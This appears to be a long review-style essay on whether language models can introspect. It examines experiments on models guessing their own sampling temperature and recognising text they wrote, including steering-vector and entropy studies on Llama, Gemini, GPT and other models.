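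Lovre didn't explain to GPT-4 what temperature was. Another commenter wondered whether it knew, because early versions of GPT-4 had learned little about language models from their training data. When Lovre asked the same version separately, it correctly described temperature as a setting for randomness.

Another commenter was surprised that there was any signal, because training on human preferences makes a model's answers more alike. Temperature still affected GPT-4, whose story at T = 1.6 was gibberish, so the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* overstates the effect when it says that such training makes temperature useless because the output is the same at every setting. Lovre's findings below 0.5 fit a weaker claim, that temperature makes little visible difference over the lower part of the range.

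### Gemini writes about elephants

Lovre tested whether models' answers were accurate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) ask whether an accurate answer would count as introspection. They count a model's statement about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the statement. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require the model to be conscious or to have direct access to the state.

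Comșa and Shanahan give an example that fails their test because it doesn't meet the causal condition. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and described reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't do. They conclude that the description most likely imitates human writers' accounts of their work in the model's training data.

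Temperature is a better subject because people have no such setting, so a model can't describe it correctly by imitating how people talk about themselves. The user also sets it separately for each request, so the value can't be in the training data. Comșa and Shanahan ran this part of the study on the older Gemini 1.0 Pro because its output varied more with temperature than Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

The first of three prompts simply asked the model to estimate its sampling temperature. Gemini usually answered that it didn't have one, unlike "traditional language models", and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. In fact, it was running at its default temperature of 1.0.

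The second prompt told Gemini that it was a language model with a temperature and asked whether the setting was high or low. At T = 0.5, Gemini listed the usual signs of each, such as surprising language for high and consistency for low. It then judged its temperature to be relatively low, citing the consistency and accuracy of its recent responses. But the conversation contained no earlier responses, only the answer it was writing. At T = 1.5, the same prompt produced a rambling answer about "shadow parameters" that never reached a verdict. A model that answered "low" whenever it gave a verdict could have produced both results.

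The third prompt asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on whether that sentence suggested a high or low temperature, and finally one word, HIGH or LOW. At T = 0.5, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth." It described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered LOW. At T = 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents." It described the imagery as whimsical and unconventional, and answered HIGH.

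According to Comșa and Shanahan, the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reached its verdict by reasoning about that style. They state that the model has no direct access to the setting. The sentence gives the model evidence of the temperature that it would otherwise lack, since the logits for the first token of an answer are the same at every temperature.

They also warn that the verdicts were not always right and that the answers varied a lot, especially at the high temperature. They did not aim to measure accuracy and left that to others. The two published examples are too few to measure it, because a model choosing HIGH or LOW at random would get both right one time in four.

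Comșa and Shanahan raise an objection to their own method. A model can take over another model's conversation and answer as if it had written the earlier turns, so a report about those turns may not be a report about itself. They try to limit this by having the model write a sentence and judge it within one response. This helps less than it seems to, because a model generates each token from only the tokens before it, so another model could take over halfway through a response as easily as between two turns.

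### Two definitions of introspection

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up and asks whether they have a fever. If the person reads it correctly, their answer is accurate, and their temperature caused it through the thermometer reading. Few people would call that introspection, since the experimenter could read the thermometer just as well.

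By their own definition, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any available to a third party at equal or lower computational cost. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation, and the model's process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Computational cost means the amount of computation, so running the same calculation on slower hardware doesn't increase it.

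The elephant answers don't qualify under this definition, because an outsider could ask Gemini for a sentence and judge its style with the same amount of computation. A model would qualify if it could infer its temperature from internal information that an outsider could get only by running a probe that takes a lot of computation.

Song and colleagues chose this definition for practical reasons. If models could introspect in their sense, people could ask a model for information that would otherwise require an outside evaluation. Asking adds nothing if the model's report is no better than what an outsider could work out from the same text.

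Comșa and Shanahan deliberately do not require privileged access for introspection, though they know many philosophers treat it as a mark of introspection. On some accounts of human self-knowledge, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting what they say and do. A model that reads its own sentence and draws a conclusion from it does something similar. Comșa and Shanahan add that the model could reason in a hidden monologue before answering, which would look more like a person reflecting. Song and colleagues reply that an outsider could still get the same ability by prompting the model.

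This reply is weaker when the outsider can't see the model's hidden reasoning. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 20-token answer. The model has much more evidence about its temperature than the user does, but only because the company withholds the reasoning. An engineer at the company who could read the reasoning would have the same evidence as the model. Whether the model has privileged access therefore depends on which third party it is compared with.

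The same is true of the model's earlier predictions, which could help it judge how surprising each word was. An engineer with the weights can easily recompute them, but an ordinary reader can't. Song and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether the third party is the engineer or the reader.

The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word. Both groups trace the model's answers to the text, and neither claims that the model can read the temperature setting. But whether the model has an advantage over other readers is a factual question, and a more useful one for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's reports about itself.

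Lovre's experiment is better evidence for the lightweight kind of introspection than the elephant examples are, because the guesses changed with the temperature setting across 200 stories. It doesn't settle whether models have the stricter kind, because nobody else guessed the temperature for comparison.

Later researchers have mostly agreed with Song and colleagues or gone further. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) cites the temperature answers as an example of reports based on cues anyone can use. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection.

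### Factual and crazy sentences

Song and colleagues suspected that the models were judging how creative the sentence was, so they also tested versions of the elephant prompt, varying creativity and temperature separately. The prompt asked for a sentence, a factual sentence or a crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from the video game World of Warcraft.

Google had withdrawn the Gemini models that Comșa and Shanahan used, so Song and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In late June 2025, they ran each of nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, which gave 567 responses per model. They excluded any response that didn't give a clear HIGH or LOW.

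Across the range of temperatures, every model nearly always answered HIGH when the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when it had asked for a factual one. The sentence's subject mattered less, though three of the four models answered HIGH more often for unicorns or murlocs than for elephants.

The result for the crazy sentences is a problem even for the lightweight definition. A model that answers HIGH at every temperature is right whenever the temperature is high. But if it would have given the same answer at T = 0, the temperature didn't cause the answer. Song and colleagues, however, allow that the procedure may still be causally sensitive enough to meet the definition, though not enough to be reliable.

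The models made a reasoning mistake that had nothing to do with access to their internal states. The prompt asked for a crazy sentence, which fully explained why the sentence was crazy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model given no style request writes a whimsical sentence 10 percent of the time at a low temperature and 40 percent at a high one. If both temperatures are equally likely, a whimsical sentence makes it 80 percent likely that the temperature was high. If the user asks for something crazy and the figures rise to 95 and 98 percent, the same sentence makes a high temperature only 51 percent likely. Any careful reader of the prompt would have adjusted for the request, but the models apparently didn't.

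The models probably learned to associate temperature with creativity from documents such as Mistral's page, but the association is weaker than those documents suggest. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that temperature correlated weakly with how novel a model's output was, moderately with how incoherent it was, and not at all with how typical it was. Mistakes and broken grammar are therefore better evidence of a model's temperature than imaginative writing is. In the elephant example, Gemini instead based its guess on unconventional imagery.

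### Guessing another model's temperature

The style experiment shows that the models used a poor cue, but they might still have judged their own sentences better than an outsider could. Song and colleagues tested this in a second study with the sentences generated at T = 0.5 or below and at T = 1.5 or above. They had all four models judge each sentence at T = 0 and compared these verdicts with the original ones.

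| Who judges | What they judge |
|---|---|
| The writer, in the same response | The sentence it has just written |
| The same model, in a new conversation | The sentence, with a note of the requested style and subject |
| Each of the other models | The same sentence and note |

None of the judges did better than chance, and the writers did no better than the other models. Song and colleagues conclude that models have some general knowledge of what high- and low-temperature text looks like, but no privileged access to their own temperature.

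The chance-level accuracy follows almost automatically from the first study. The low and high groups each have six temperatures, so each style has as many low sentences as high ones. A judge that answers HIGH for every crazy sentence and LOW for every factual one will be right exactly half the time, even if the sentences contain other evidence of their temperature. The second study therefore adds little to the evidence that the models are bad at this task, but it does add a comparison with outsiders.

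This comparison is rare in research on whether models can report on themselves. Ferrara (2026) reviewed the controls used in that research in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and found that only this study had a truly independent observer of the model's visible output. The comparison is also enough to reject a claim of introspection in Song and colleagues' sense, because the model has no advantage if any outsider does as well with the same amount of computation. Beating three other models wouldn't have established an advantage, because some other outside method might still do better.

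However, two judges who are both guessing will always look equally accurate. The result counts against any strong direct channel from the temperature setting to the answer, since a model with one would have been right regardless of style. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can read clues in its own text better than others can, because none of the judges in this study read those clues successfully.

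The comparison between a writer and the same model in a new conversation is also confounded by a difference in temperature. The writers gave their verdicts at the temperature being tested, so a writer at T = 2 also reasoned at T = 2, while the judges always worked at T = 0. Reasoning at a high temperature could have canceled out any advantage from having written the sentence. Lovre avoided this problem by sampling all the guesses at T = 1.

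The number of sentences also limits what the null result can rule out. Twelve temperatures, nine prompts and three runs give at most 324 sentences per model. In a sample that size, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points, so a model with a true accuracy of 53 percent would look like it was guessing. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because three runs of one prompt at T = 0 will often give nearly the same sentence.

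### Stories and single sentences

GPT-4 could guess its temperature to some extent, but the four later models couldn't. One likely reason is that a story contains much more evidence than a sentence.

In the earlier example, one token has a probability of 0.997 at each position and a second token has 0.003. At T = 0.5 the second token almost never appears. At T = 1.5 it has a 2 percent chance at each position, so 66 percent of 20-token sentences don't contain it and look exactly like the ones at T = 0.5. A perfect reader choosing between the two temperatures would be right about 67 percent of the time. With a 500-token story, the reader would almost never be wrong.

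Errors also build on each other in a long text. The opening of Lovre's story at T = 1.6 is strange but readable, and it could pass for an ornate fairy tale. The text becomes incoherent only later. Someone who saw only the first 14 words would have to judge their style, as the models in the single-sentence tests did.

Length may not be the whole explanation. Many models produce nonsense well below T = 2, as Dubois and colleagues found with Llama-3.2-3B, so one might expect some of the sentences above 1.5 to have been visibly broken and the judges to have recognized them. Perhaps heavily post-trained models like GPT-4o can usually finish one sentence before errors appear. The judges may also have based their answers on creativity and ignored visible errors. Or the most garbled responses may never have reached a clear HIGH or LOW and so dropped out of the first study, which would have removed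 the easiest cases from its results.

The two tests also asked for different kinds of answers. GPT-4 gave a number, so a slightly higher guess for a slightly odder story counted in its favor. The later models had to choose between two words, which hides small differences. A model might be a little less sure of LOW after an odd factual sentence and still answer LOW every time. Ferrara found something like this in a different experiment, where he altered a model's internal computation and asked it whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial he could score, but its stated confidence varied. In a random pair of one altered and one unaltered trial, confidence was higher in the unaltered one about 65 percent of the time.

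The null result therefore leaves open whether the same four models could have ranked longer texts by temperature. It shows that a model's one-word answer about a single sentence is worthless as evidence of its temperature, at least when the user has asked for a particular style. Lovre's result comes from one informal experiment on one version of one model, and garbled stories may account for much of it.

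### How to test for an advantage

A better test would use matched pairs of long texts. The researchers would ask a model for two stories from the same prompt, for example one at T = 0.7 and one at T = 1.1, in random order, and then ask it which was sampled at the higher temperature. Both stories would have the same requested style, so the model couldn't use the style to answer. Lovre also suggested pairs, as a cleaner and more natural test that would give a simple accuracy score.

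The researchers could change the temperature between the two stories within one conversation, so that both stories would appear in the model's own turns. They would always sample the verdict at the same low temperature. People who didn't know the settings would first remove any pair with a visibly broken story, since anyone can spot those without special access.

People and unrelated models would also judge the same pairs, to show how well a reader can do from the text alone, without the writer's probabilities. The unrelated models should see the stories in their own turns, as if they had written them, so that all the models have the same context. A copy of the writer given exactly the same transcript would be useless as a comparison, because it would compute the same answer up to rounding.

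The researchers would also estimate each temperature from the writer's logits with Mikhaylovskiy's method, to show how much evidence the stories contained. If the method ordered nearly every pair correctly while the writer was at chance, the writer would be failing to use the available evidence. If both were near chance, the stories would be too short or the temperatures too close together to test the writer.

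If the writer ordered 78 percent of the pairs correctly and the best outside reader 73 percent, that would suggest the writer was using its own predictions, which the others could only approximate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 1,200 pairs for each reader if the two judged separate sets, and fewer if both judged the same pairs. They would then have to repeat the test with stories by a similar model, because the writer might be a better judge of stories in general.

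Three 2026 papers discuss the earlier result without repeating the temperature test. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal states. Ferrara, and separately Singh and colleagues, tested whether models notice changes to those states. Repeating the temperature test on the newest commercial models would be difficult because many no longer let users set the temperature. Open-weight models do, and they also provide the logits needed for the calculation.

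## Models asked to pick out their own writing

Recognizing its own writing seems easier for a model than identifying the temperature it was running at. Researchers usually test this recognition by having a model write something, pasting the text into a new conversation and asking who wrote it. Some teams report that models usually answer correctly, while others report that models do no better than chance.

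A new conversation starts without the KV cache from the original run, so the model no longer has anything it computed while writing. It can use only the text, what it learned in training about its own style, and how well its own predictions fit the words. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests of what the paper calls awareness in language models, defines self-recognition as recognizing one's own traces "without contextual memory". The paper compares this to a person who can tell, long afterward, that they and not Van Gogh painted a picture. The comparison is loose, because the painter may also remember painting it.

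### Three test formats and their shortcuts

In the paired format, the model gets two texts on the same subject and must pick the one it wrote. Guessing scores 50 percent, but any consistent difference between the two authors can raise the score. If the model's summaries are usually longer than people's, it can pick the longer one. If it picks the better text, it will score well when it writes better than the other author and below chance when it writes worse.

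In the single format, the model gets one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. It has nothing to compare the text with, so the score depends heavily on its general tendency to answer yes. A model that always answers no will be right half the time if half the texts are its own, and 90 percent of the time if only one in ten is.

In the third format, the model chooses the author from a list, so it must know its own name as well as its own style. With ten equally common authors, a model that always names the same one scores 10 percent, the same as random guessing.

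Three groups published influential results in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng used the paired format with summaries and found that several models, including Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, could pick out their own. They were mainly interested in self-preference, a model's tendency to give its own texts higher marks when grading. Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset includes a harder test, in which a model continues a passage by a human writer and later has to tell its continuation from the real one. Several larger models beat chance, but Llama-2-7b-chat did not. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. The models tended to choose the answer they judged best, whoever had written it.

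AwarenessBench adapts the test by Laine and colleagues and splits it into two tasks. In the first, the model is given its own continuation and the human one, labeled Entity 1 and Entity 2, and has to identify which entity it is. In the second, it is given a labeled pair and has to match two new texts to the same two entities. A model can do the second task by comparing styles, without identifying which entity it is, so a good average over both tasks is weaker evidence of self-recognition than a good score on the first. Li and colleagues tested 18 models and report that only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 percent on all 15 abilities they measured, so it beat chance on this one.

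### Llama 3 and its base model

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, 2025) is the most detailed study of one model. It used four collections of about 1,000 texts each. Three contained summaries or similar short answers, based on CNN news stories, BBC news stories and Wikipedia articles respectively. The fourth contained continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The prompt included the original article or opening and the writer's instructions, so the model could consider what it would have written.

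In the paired format, Llama at first did well at picking out its own writing, both against human writers and, in most collections, against other AI models. This was partly because it tended to choose the longer text, and its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four collections. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, Llama could still tell its writing from people's, though usually less reliably. It mostly could no longer tell its writing from that of other AI models. The main exception was text by its own base model, which was sometimes visibly broken.

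They scored the single format by comparing the probability of "Yes" for Llama's text with the probability of "Yes" for the human text, rather than by counting yes and no answers. If the two probabilities were 4 percent and 3 percent, Llama would almost always answer no to both, but the pair would count as correct. The score therefore measures whether the model can rank the texts, not whether its answers are right. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which Llama's text had the lower perplexity, calculated from Llama's own probabilities.

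| Texts | Post-trained model correct | Base model correct | Own text has lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 57% | 50% | 80% |
| BBC one-sentence summaries | 61% | 50% | 54% |
| Wikipedia answers | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| Continuations | 66% | 49% | 99% |

The 52 percent for Wikipedia answers could easily be due to chance, but the other three results for the post-trained model are unlikely to be. The base model performed at chance level on all four.

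Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that Llama probably learned its own style during post-training, when it was trained on its own answers. The base model's results in the paired format with uncut texts support this. The base model also used length, but it tended to choose the shorter texts even though its own were longer. The post-trained model had apparently learned whether its own texts were the longer or the shorter ones.

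Another explanation for the mistake is that the base model was answering as a human. It is trained to continue text written mostly by people, so if a prompt asks "which of these did you write?", "you" is probably a human, and the shorter, human text is a sensible choice. On this view, post-training may have taught Llama that it is an AI assistant, and it could then pick out its own text from general knowledge of how assistants write.

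Llama used more than style to pick out its own writing. When the researchers removed the article and the instructions from the prompt, accuracy stayed at 66 percent on the continuations but fell from 61 to 41 percent on the BBC summaries. A BBC summary is a single sentence of 20 to 30 words, which leaves little room for a recognizable style. With the article available, Llama may have been able to judge whether it would have picked the same facts.

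### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for where in Llama the answer forms. They started with 734 pairs of texts that Llama had judged correctly and with high confidence, then asked it about each text again as a choice between two options, such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it". Llama got both texts right in 290 pairs. For these, they averaged the hidden states for Llama's own texts and subtracted the average for the human texts. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that points from "someone else wrote this" toward "I wrote this". They then removed the parts of the vector that only favored certain output words, such as "A" over "B" or "I" over "he".

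Adding the vector to Llama's middle-layer hidden states while it answered made Llama claim it had written every text in the test, whoever the real author was, and subtracting the vector made Llama deny writing any of them. Without either change, Llama attributed a news passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, perhaps at *The New York Times*, but with the vector added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

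Adding the vector during an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names didn't change Llama's answers, so it doesn't just make the model say yes more often. The vector also worked when the researchers added it only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer. In the paired format, where the answer is just "1" or "2", Llama then tended to choose whichever text they had added it to. But the vector represents something broader than authorship, since adding it also made Llama claim to be Optimus Prime, which the prompt described as a humanoid robot made by Tesla.

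These experiments show that the vector can control what Llama claims, but they are weaker evidence that Llama uses it to tell texts apart. When the researchers removed the vector from the hidden states where Llama answers, the share of texts Llama claimed to have written fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, both for its own texts and for human ones. When they removed it from the text's tokens instead, Llama became less sure of the correct answer in 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect. How strongly a text activated the vector was also only weakly correlated with whether Llama claimed the text, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 in absolute value, which account for about 2 percent of the variation.

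The texts that activate the vector most are cheerful, supportive and conversational. One includes the advice to be "open and honest with others". The texts that activate it in the opposite direction include rude forum posts and a technical abstract about computing. The early layers of the base model respond in the same way, but the response affects the answer only in the post-trained model. Llama seems to treat writing as its own when it is the kind its developers trained it to produce.

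### Perplexity and self-preference

A model could recognize its own writing by its low perplexity. A judge that always chose the text with lower perplexity would have been right about 99 percent of the continuation pairs and 80 percent of the CNN pairs, much better than Llama did in the single format. On the BBC summaries, where perplexity is a poor guide, Llama did better than that judge would have.

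In the paired format, Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether Llama was more likely to claim a text when it had lower perplexity than the other text. The correlations were at most 0.16 and usually in the wrong direction. They conclude that Llama wasn't using perplexity. This is convincing for raw perplexity, but they didn't test surprise minus entropy, which is a better sign of who chose the words.

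Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that models favor text with low perplexity, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so a model that grades this way will usually favor its own work even if it doesn't recognize it.

This is compatible with the results for Llama, because judging which text is better is a different task from judging who wrote it. A model could prefer predictable text when it grades but ignore predictability when it judges authorship. Self-preference would then not be evidence of self-recognition, and removing one might not affect the other.

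The perplexity measurements suggest a way to test whether a model favors its own writing because it recognizes it or because the text has low perplexity. Llama 3's summaries had lower perplexity than Claude 2's in 88 percent of the CNN pairs and 71 percent of the BBC pairs. Against Llama-2-13b-chat, the figures were only 46 and 53 percent. If Llama 3 graded by perplexity, it should therefore favor its own summaries over Claude 2's but hardly at all over Llama 2's. If it favored them just as strongly over Llama 2's, perplexity couldn't be the explanation, and recognition would become more plausible. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't ask Llama 3 to grade the texts, so their results don't settle this.

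### Ten models and a list of names

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, all at a temperature of 0.7. The texts were stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then judged all the texts, first saying whether it had written each one, yes or no, and then choosing the author from a list of the ten models.

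In the yes-or-no test, the models were right 82 percent of the time on short texts and 72 percent on long ones. Always answering no would have scored 90 percent. Most models answered no to nearly everything, but a few claimed far too many texts as their own. The model with the lowest accuracy on the long texts scored 11 percent, so it must have claimed at least 87 percent of the texts written by others. It was presumably Gemini, which answered yes to most of the long texts.

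A model can score below 90 percent accuracy and still be able to recognize its own writing. For example, a model that labeled 80 percent of its own texts and only 20 percent of everyone else's as its own would clearly be good at the task, but its accuracy would be 80 percent, worse than if it always answered no. Bai and colleagues therefore also report F1, which combines how often a model is right when it labels a text as its own with the share of its own texts that it identifies. The model in the example would have an F1 of 44 percent, compared with 18 percent for a model that labeled every text as its own.

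All ten models had an F1 below 30 percent, so none was as good as the imaginary judge. Some could still have a weaker ability to recognize their own writing, because a judge that was right about 65 percent of its own texts and 65 percent of the others would have an F1 of only 27 percent.

The models did no better on the list test, naming the right author about 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They chose a GPT or Claude model for 94 percent of the short texts and 98 percent of the long ones, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

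When Bai and colleagues asked each of the ten models "Who are you?" ten times, nine named the right model family every time. The tenth, GLM-4.5, said it was Claude in half of its answers. But a model that knows its family may still not recognize its exact name on a list. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 dismissed the option "gpt-5" because it thought no such model had been released. Its training data probably predated the release.

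The reasoning traces suggest that the models chose authors by reputation. They often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and attributed good writing to them. This resembles Davidson and colleagues' finding that models chose the best answer, except that here they chose the most admired author. In another trace, GPT-5 took the phrase "not merely X but Y" as a sign of Claude, but the author was Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. GPT-5 may have picked up the association from its training data.

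Some of the "no" answers may reflect a policy on claiming authorship. GPT-5 explained one of them by saying that it wasn't a good idea to claim authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues also mention the possibility that companies deliberately train models not to recognize themselves, to avoid making them seem conscious. Yes-or-no answers can't show whether a model is following such a policy or is unable to recognize its own text. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes", as Ackerman and Panickssery did, could reveal that a model has this ability even when it answers "no".

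### A classifier that reads hidden states

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, argue that models have such a hidden ability. They tested three small open models, versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, in the single format and counted only the written answers. On average, the models were right 39, 49 and 49 percent of the time, respectively. After the researchers applied a method they call Cognitive Surgery, the averages rose to 83, 66 and 88 percent.

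The method uses a model's hidden states to identify its writing, without training the model to do so. It first collects hidden states from the last layer while the model reads labeled texts, some its own and some by another author. For each group, it finds the 64 directions that best describe the hidden states. A separate calculation then attributes a new text to the author whose directions fit it better, and the method pushes the model's hidden state toward the output word for that answer.

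The push is strong enough that making it stronger hardly changes the accuracy, so the model's final answer is mostly the classifier's answer. The higher scores therefore show how well a classifier can sort texts by author when it can use the model's hidden states and labeled examples. For Qwen, the classifier was right 99.5 percent of the time against human writers, 94 percent against ChatGPT, and only 66 percent against Llama.

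Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model distinguishes its own text internally but loses the information when it converts its hidden state into a word. But they also found that Qwen's hidden states separate human text from ChatGPT text, and Qwen wrote neither. The hidden states may represent many features of style without marking any style as the model's own. To test this, the researchers could train the same classifier on Llama's hidden states to recognize Qwen's writing. If it did as well as the classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states, Qwen would have no advantage in recognizing its own text.

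Zhou and colleagues disagree with Ackerman and Panickssery partly because they scored the models differently. Zhou and colleagues counted only right answers, which Llama gave 45 percent of the time when the other author was human. Ackerman and Panickssery counted small differences in probability, and a slightly older Llama scored 52 to 66 percent. The two papers also used different texts. Zhou and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence that models do no better than chance in the single format, but the figures they quote are for the base model.

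### Librarians, pirates and the Assistant

The best scores come from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) tested the model on one-sentence summaries of news articles, about 30 per condition. He recorded the probability it gave to the answer "Me" rather than counting answers. This probability was between 0.85 and 0.88 for the model's own summaries and close to zero for summaries by people.

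The sampling temperature made almost no difference to these answers up to T = 1, so they contain almost no information about which ordinary temperature produced the text. The probability of "Me" fell sharply only at T = 2.5 and above.

Asvin G. then had the model summarize 30 articles at T = 0.7 in each of 22 roles, such as librarian, professor, pirate, dragon or Shakespeare. He assigned each role by telling the model "You are" followed by the role. Afterward, he gave the summaries to the same model with no role, which he calls the Assistant, and asked whether it had written them. The Assistant gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's.

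The Assistant also made the opposite mistake, claiming summaries by the Llama base model, which has different weights, about as confidently as its own. If the answers depended on which network had produced a text, the model should have claimed the pirate's summaries and rejected the base model's. It did the opposite, which makes sense if its answers depended on whether a text resembled the Assistant's writing.

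He also had the model judge every role's summaries while playing each role. On average, it claimed the summaries it had written in the same role with a probability of 0.78. For two different roles, the result could depend on which one was judging. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

To explain the pattern, G. measured the average entropy of the model's predictions as it read each summary. He compared its entropy when it read a role's summaries as the Assistant with its entropy when it read them in that role. A pirate's sentence, for example, is easier to predict for a model that has been told it is a pirate. The more the Assistant's entropy exceeded the role's, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the summaries as its own, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 roles.

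The same formula failed when the model judged as a pirate, a dragon or another distinctive character. It worked better to compare how certain the model's predictions were in its current role with how certain they would have been as the Assistant. The model tended to claim a text if its predictions were more certain in its current role, regardless of which role had written the text. He also tried each of the 22 roles in place of the Assistant in this comparison, and the Assistant was among the three best choices for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

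He speculates that the model weighs two hypotheses, that its current character wrote the text and that the Assistant did. Post-training makes the Assistant the default character, so it may be the only alternative the model can always compare with. The correlations can't confirm this explanation. When he used the pattern to predict the claims of characters he had left out, his predictions correlated with the real values at 0.47, so much of the variation remains unexplained.

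Low entropy alone doesn't make the model claim a text. When it reads a famous passage it has memorized, such as one from the Declaration of Independence, its entropy is very low, but it correctly denies having written it. This agrees with Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that predictability isn't enough. The model may also know who wrote the passage, so the example doesn't show how it judges unfamiliar text.

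Asvin G. also shifted the model's hidden states along a direction related to entropy, using 20 of the model's own summaries and 20 human ones. Shifting them toward low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to 0.99 for both groups, and shifting them toward high entropy lowered it to 0.05. Most of the effect came from the tokens before the summary, such as the instructions. When Asvin G. shifted the hidden states only at the summary's tokens, a strong shift in either direction made the model stop claiming its own work. As with Ackerman and Panickssery's vector, the shift can make the model claim or deny a text regardless of who wrote it, so it doesn't show how the model tells texts apart.

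### What a correct answer shows

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the clearest successes are against human writers and most of the failures are against other AI models. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the same small model succeeded against human writers and failed against other models once the texts were equal in length. Assistants from different companies have been trained toward similar goals, so their writing may be more alike than any of it is like a person's. A model can therefore pass a test against human writers by recognizing assistant-like writing in general.

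The studies also tested different models. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than the small models in the other studies, and Ackerman and Panickssery found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than their small Llama on the Wikipedia answers. But the large commercial models that Bai and colleagues tested did badly, so size isn't enough when a model has to name itself or tends to answer no. None of the models in these studies is newer than August 2025, and current models might do better or might have stronger habits of claiming or denying authorship.

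Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model has a record of writing the text. If a journalist happened to write the same sentence as Llama, Llama would assign "Me" the same probability for both copies, because its input would be identical.

A high score would show that the model is familiar with a style and connects it with itself. That familiarity most likely comes from post-training, since base models fail. Documents could also contribute, especially for models that people have written about for years. Either way, an outsider could learn the same style from enough labeled examples. Bai and colleagues had nine other models judge each model's texts under the same conditions, and the model that wrote the texts had no clear advantage.

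## Llama grows more certain when it reads its own text

When a model denies having written a text, it may be unable to tell, or it may have learned in post-training not to claim authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey avoided this problem in *From Simulation to Enaction* by not asking models about authorship. In their main experiments, they had models read texts and calculated the entropy of each next-token prediction. Post-trained models were more certain about the next token when the text so far was their own.

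A model could react like this without being able to report it. The reaction could also have a simple cause unrelated to authorship, and several of the experiments suggest what it might be.

### Chat answers and web pages

Much of the work used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same model that G. asked to play librarians and pirates. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on text from web pages.

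An entropy of 1.74 nats is about that of an even choice among five or six tokens. An entropy of 0.02 nats is almost complete certainty, as in the earlier example where one token had a probability of 0.997 and the only alternative had 0.003. So at half the positions in Llama's answers, the text gives a reader almost no evidence about the temperature.

This comparison shows little about authorship because the two kinds of text also differ in other ways. A question such as "What causes earthquakes?" has a standard answer that appears in similar words on thousands of pages, while a web page could be an advertisement, a recipe or an argument. The answers also came in chat format, after a question that made their subject clear. And developers train assistants on text that looks much more like these answers than like the average web page. Any of these differences could lower the entropy even if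 someone else had written the answers.

### Five models read one another's answers

A fairer comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only the author. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models answer 20 open-ended questions, then had each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own set. If each model's lowest entropy had been equally likely to fall on any of the five sets, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 3,125.

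The effect must depend on the match between reader and writer, because if one model had written blander answers than the others, all five readers would have been most certain about that model's text. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is typically three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The gap between Llama's chat answers and web pages was nearly 90-fold, so most of it probably came from something other than authorship.

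They also presented text in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no chat formatting, and found the drop in entropy mainly in the assistant's turn. The formatting itself may account for some of this. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates made the output of post-trained models less varied in meaning and topic than simpler prompts did.

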